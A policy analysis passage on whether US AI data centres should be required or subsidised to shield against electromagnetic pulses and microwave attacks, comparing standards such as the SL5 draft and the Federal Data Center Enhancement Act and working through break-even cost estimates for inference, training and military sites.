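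The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 sets minimum requirements for US federal data centres. The bill introduced in the Senate listed information security and protection against power failures, intruders and natural disasters. According to the federal Chief Information Officers Council, the act and its implementing memorandum were due to expire on 30 September 2026. TechRadar reported before that date that no replacement had been confirmed.

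| Document | Force | Leakage of information | Strong fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) | voluntary | shielded rooms and racks | silent |
| NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson) | voluntary | silent on emissions | silent |
| NIST catalogue, as used by FedRAMP | baseline controls required for approval | optional control | optional control |
| Federal Data Center Enhancement Act | federal sites only | no specific requirement | no specific requirement |
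| Foundation for American Innovation | analysis | calls most standards too weak | executive summary silent |
| Security Industry Association | voluntary | silent | silent |

European rules also appear not to require shielding. APC Technology Group, which has a commercial interest in selling it, notes that the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive does not mention shielding and that the British government's guidance does not prescribe it.

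In June 2026 a member of the US Congress proposed a programme to build and test highly secure AI data centres. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Houchin, 2026) would have the Department of Defense study sabotage, physical security and the cost of new and converted sites. The text does not mention electromagnetic attack, but the programme would be well suited to measuring an AI server's immunity to it.

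### The case for a mandate

In *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them* (2025), Annie Chestnut Tutor and Wilson Beaver of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argue that Congress should require data centers to guard against electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. Otherwise, they say, developers decide for themselves whether to do so. They would add both threats and "specific hardening standards" to the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act, and have Congress consider paying to harden existing sites.

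The best argument for requiring or subsidising protection is that many people depend on a few buildings. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes a fault at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia in October 2025 that disrupted banking, logistics and government work. An operator weighs its own lost revenue but has little reason to count the losses of the banks and hospitals that rely on it, so it will tend to buy less protection than society would want. A mandate or a subsidy could correct this.

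The second argument is that shielding is easier to install during construction. A builder can weld a steel lining and bring all the cables in at one place before the servers arrive. In a finished building, the same work means moving pipes and power lines around equipment that is already earning money. Tutor and Beaver call conversion the "harder, costlier sell". Guo and Tomlinson make the same point about security in general, but neither source gives a figure.

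Tutor and Beaver weaken their case by claiming that a pulse or a solar storm would wipe out all electronics in its path, which even the more pessimistic experts on HEMP reject. They also write that their amendment would protect all new data centres, but the act covers only federal ones. The amendment would therefore miss the privately funded AI sites in Texas that their article opens with. If the act has expired, Congress would need a new law anyway.

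### The case against

Nobody knows the probability of an attack, and there are too few recorded crimes to estimate it. The Security Industry Association wants formal risk assessments, "not assumptions", to guide spending. That is a reason to avoid a blanket mandate, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. An assessor who leaves out electromagnetic attack because its probability can't be estimated is also relying on an assumption.

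Data centres also need money to protect against other dangers. Drones have already hit data centres in the Gulf, the grid fails in ordinary storms, and intruders steal data. Shielding does almost nothing against these, while a second site with spare capacity helps against most threats to a single building. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says the Virginia fault appeared to be a software fault, so shielding would not have prevented it, but a working switch-over to another region might have limited the damage.

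Critics can also object that a protected data centre is of little use without electricity and networks. This objection is strong in the case of HEMP, which could bring down the grid across several states, though shielding could still save the servers for use once power returns. The objection is much weaker for an attack from a van with a microwave source, because the grid and the telephone network would keep working.

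A mandate also has to specify a level of protection, and the right level depends on the immunity of AI servers. Until someone tests them, a legislator who writes 30 or 80 dB into law is guessing, and could impose high costs on operators or give them a false sense of safety.

### What shielding might cost

None of these proposals includes a cost estimate for shielding. The steel itself is cheap, and most of the expense is in welding, doors, vents, filters and tests. A hall 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 8 metres high has about 12,400 square metres of walls, floor and roof. Lining it with steel 3 millimetres thick takes about 290 tonnes, which costs around $300,000 at an assumed $1,000 a tonne.

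Price quotes for protection call for some caution because those who know the prices best have a stake in them. A company that sells shielding may leave out maintenance and downtime, and an operator facing a mandate has a reason to give a high figure.

The following example therefore uses assumed figures throughout. Protection pays for itself when the loss it prevents in an average year equals its annual cost:

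p = A / (r × L)

Here *p* is the break-even probability of an attack in a year, *A* is the annual cost of protection, *L* is the loss from one attack on an unprotected site, and *r* is the share of that loss the protection prevents.

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators. Each costs $50,000 to replace, including its share of the server, and an hour of its work is worth $2. Shielding prevents 90% of the loss, adds $100 million to the construction cost, and lasts 20 years. Tests and repairs cost another $5 million a year, so *A* is $10 million.

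| Effect of one attack on the unprotected site | Loss | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after 25 minutes | $83,000 | about 130 attacks a year |
| Halt of one day | $4.8 million | about 2.3 attacks a year |
| Halt of 30 days | $144 million | 7.7% a year (one attack in 13 years) |
| A tenth of the accelerators destroyed, halt of 30 days | $644 million | 1.7% a year (one in 58 years) |
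| All accelerators destroyed, halt of six months | $5.9 billion | 0.19% a year (one in 530 years) |

The sum ignores interest. At 8% a year, the annual cost would rise to about $15 million and every break-even frequency by half.

The severity of the attack matters far more than the exact price of the shield. Doubling the price of construction raises the break-even frequency by half, whereas going from a one-day halt to the loss of every accelerator lowers it more than a thousandfold. A single burst from a microwave source would most likely cause one of the first two effects, and no plausible number of such attacks would justify the shield. Justifying it would require showing that an attacker could destroy hardware or keep the site down for weeks.

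If HEMP also cut the power for those 30 days, the shield would save the accelerators but not the working time. In the fourth row, the break-even probability would rise only from 1.7% to 2.2%, because most of the loss is hardware. In the third row, the shield would save nothing. The objection about power is therefore decisive only if the servers would survive without a shield.

Conversion looks much worse. If it cost $300 million and the building had ten years left, the annual cost would be $35 million. The break-even probability would be 27% for a 30-day halt and 6% for the loss of a tenth of the accelerators. Closing the site for two weeks during the work would cost another $67 million.

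A shield is harder to justify once cheaper measures are in place. Suppose that surge protectors, field detectors and spare cooling controllers cost $1 million a year and prevent half the loss from a 30-day halt. They pay for themselves if the chance of such a halt is at least 1.4% a year. A shield added to them would prevent only a further 40% of the loss, so its break-even probability rises from 7.7% to about 17%. It makes sense to buy the cheaper measures first and then ask whether the remaining risk justifies a shield.

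A mandate or subsidy could make sense when the shield is worth its cost to society but the operator would not buy it voluntarily. If customers and the public lose ten times as much as the operator in a 30-day halt, the total loss is about $1.6 billion. By the same formula, the shield is then worth its cost to society if the annual probability of such a halt is at least 0.7%, but the operator would not buy it below 7.7%.

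A rough count suggests that the risk from local attacks is even lower for most sites. Tutor and Beaver put the number of American data centres at over 5,000. If each faced a 0.7% annual risk, about 35 attacks a year would each close a data centre for a month. Even with heavy under-reporting, somebody would surely have noticed. A few prominent sites could still face a higher risk. The count also does not apply to HEMP, since one explosion could expose thousands of data centres at once. The probability of HEMP is the probability of a nuclear attack, which a government can judge better than a company can. That is a reason for the government to pay for HEMP protection wherever it wants it.

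A general duty to shield AI data centres is therefore hard to defend on present evidence. It would be easier to justify a narrower rule, which could require large new sites to include electromagnetic attack in their risk assessments, bring cables in at one place and leave room for filters. These steps cost little during construction and would make later shielding cheaper if tests showed that AI servers were vulnerable. Thiergart and colleagues take a similar approach to SL5, putting the slowest construction work first so that companies can still choose the full standard later.

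### Inference, training and military sites

A commercial inference site can reasonably do without a shield because its requests can move to another city, and spare capacity there also protects against fires and software faults. The first two protection levels of the National Coordinating Center for Communications, which require no shielding, suit such a site. The owner should add distance from public roads, which costs least when the company is choosing the land, and should rehearse moving requests to the backup site. A site that serves hospitals or emergency services needs more protection, but a tested backup should still come before a shielded hall.

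A frontier training site, where a company develops its most capable models, will already have shielded rooms and racks to prevent theft if it follows the SL5 draft. It would then pay only for the additions needed to protect against strong fields, including pulse-rated surge protectors, tests with incoming fields, and shielding for cooling controllers outside the room. If these additions cost $1 million a year and prevented half the loss from a 30-day halt, they would break even at a 1.4% annual chance of such a halt, like the cheap measures above. The loss may also exceed the accelerators' rental value of $144 million, because a company in a close race could value a lost month at far more.

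The SL5 draft could make an attack on a single building more damaging. To prevent theft, it confines each group of computers that holds protected weights to one facility and bars direct network links between such groups. This may make it impractical to train across several sites, which would let the other buildings continue after an attack on one. Backup checkpoints too large for the permitted outgoing connection would have to travel on encrypted drives. With one delivery a day, losing a building could mean losing a day or more of training, at about $4.8 million per day under the assumed price. That risk is probably acceptable for most companies in exchange for keeping the weights secure, but they should consider it when deciding whether to follow the draft.

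For a military site, an average over all years can mislead, because a computer that helps to command forces in a nuclear war has to work on the day of the attack, however unlikely an attack is in any given year. The full military standard makes sense there if the generators, fuel and communication links are equally protected. WBDG advises writing HEMP requirements into military contracts, which avoids a later dispute with the builder.

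A data centre's location on a military base does not by itself justify that expense. Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026) describes plans for private data centres on Army land. The condition some legislators want to impose on them concerns components from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The operator of a commercial inference service on such a site could reasonably choose the same protection as it would elsewhere, unless the armed forces would depend on the service during an attack.
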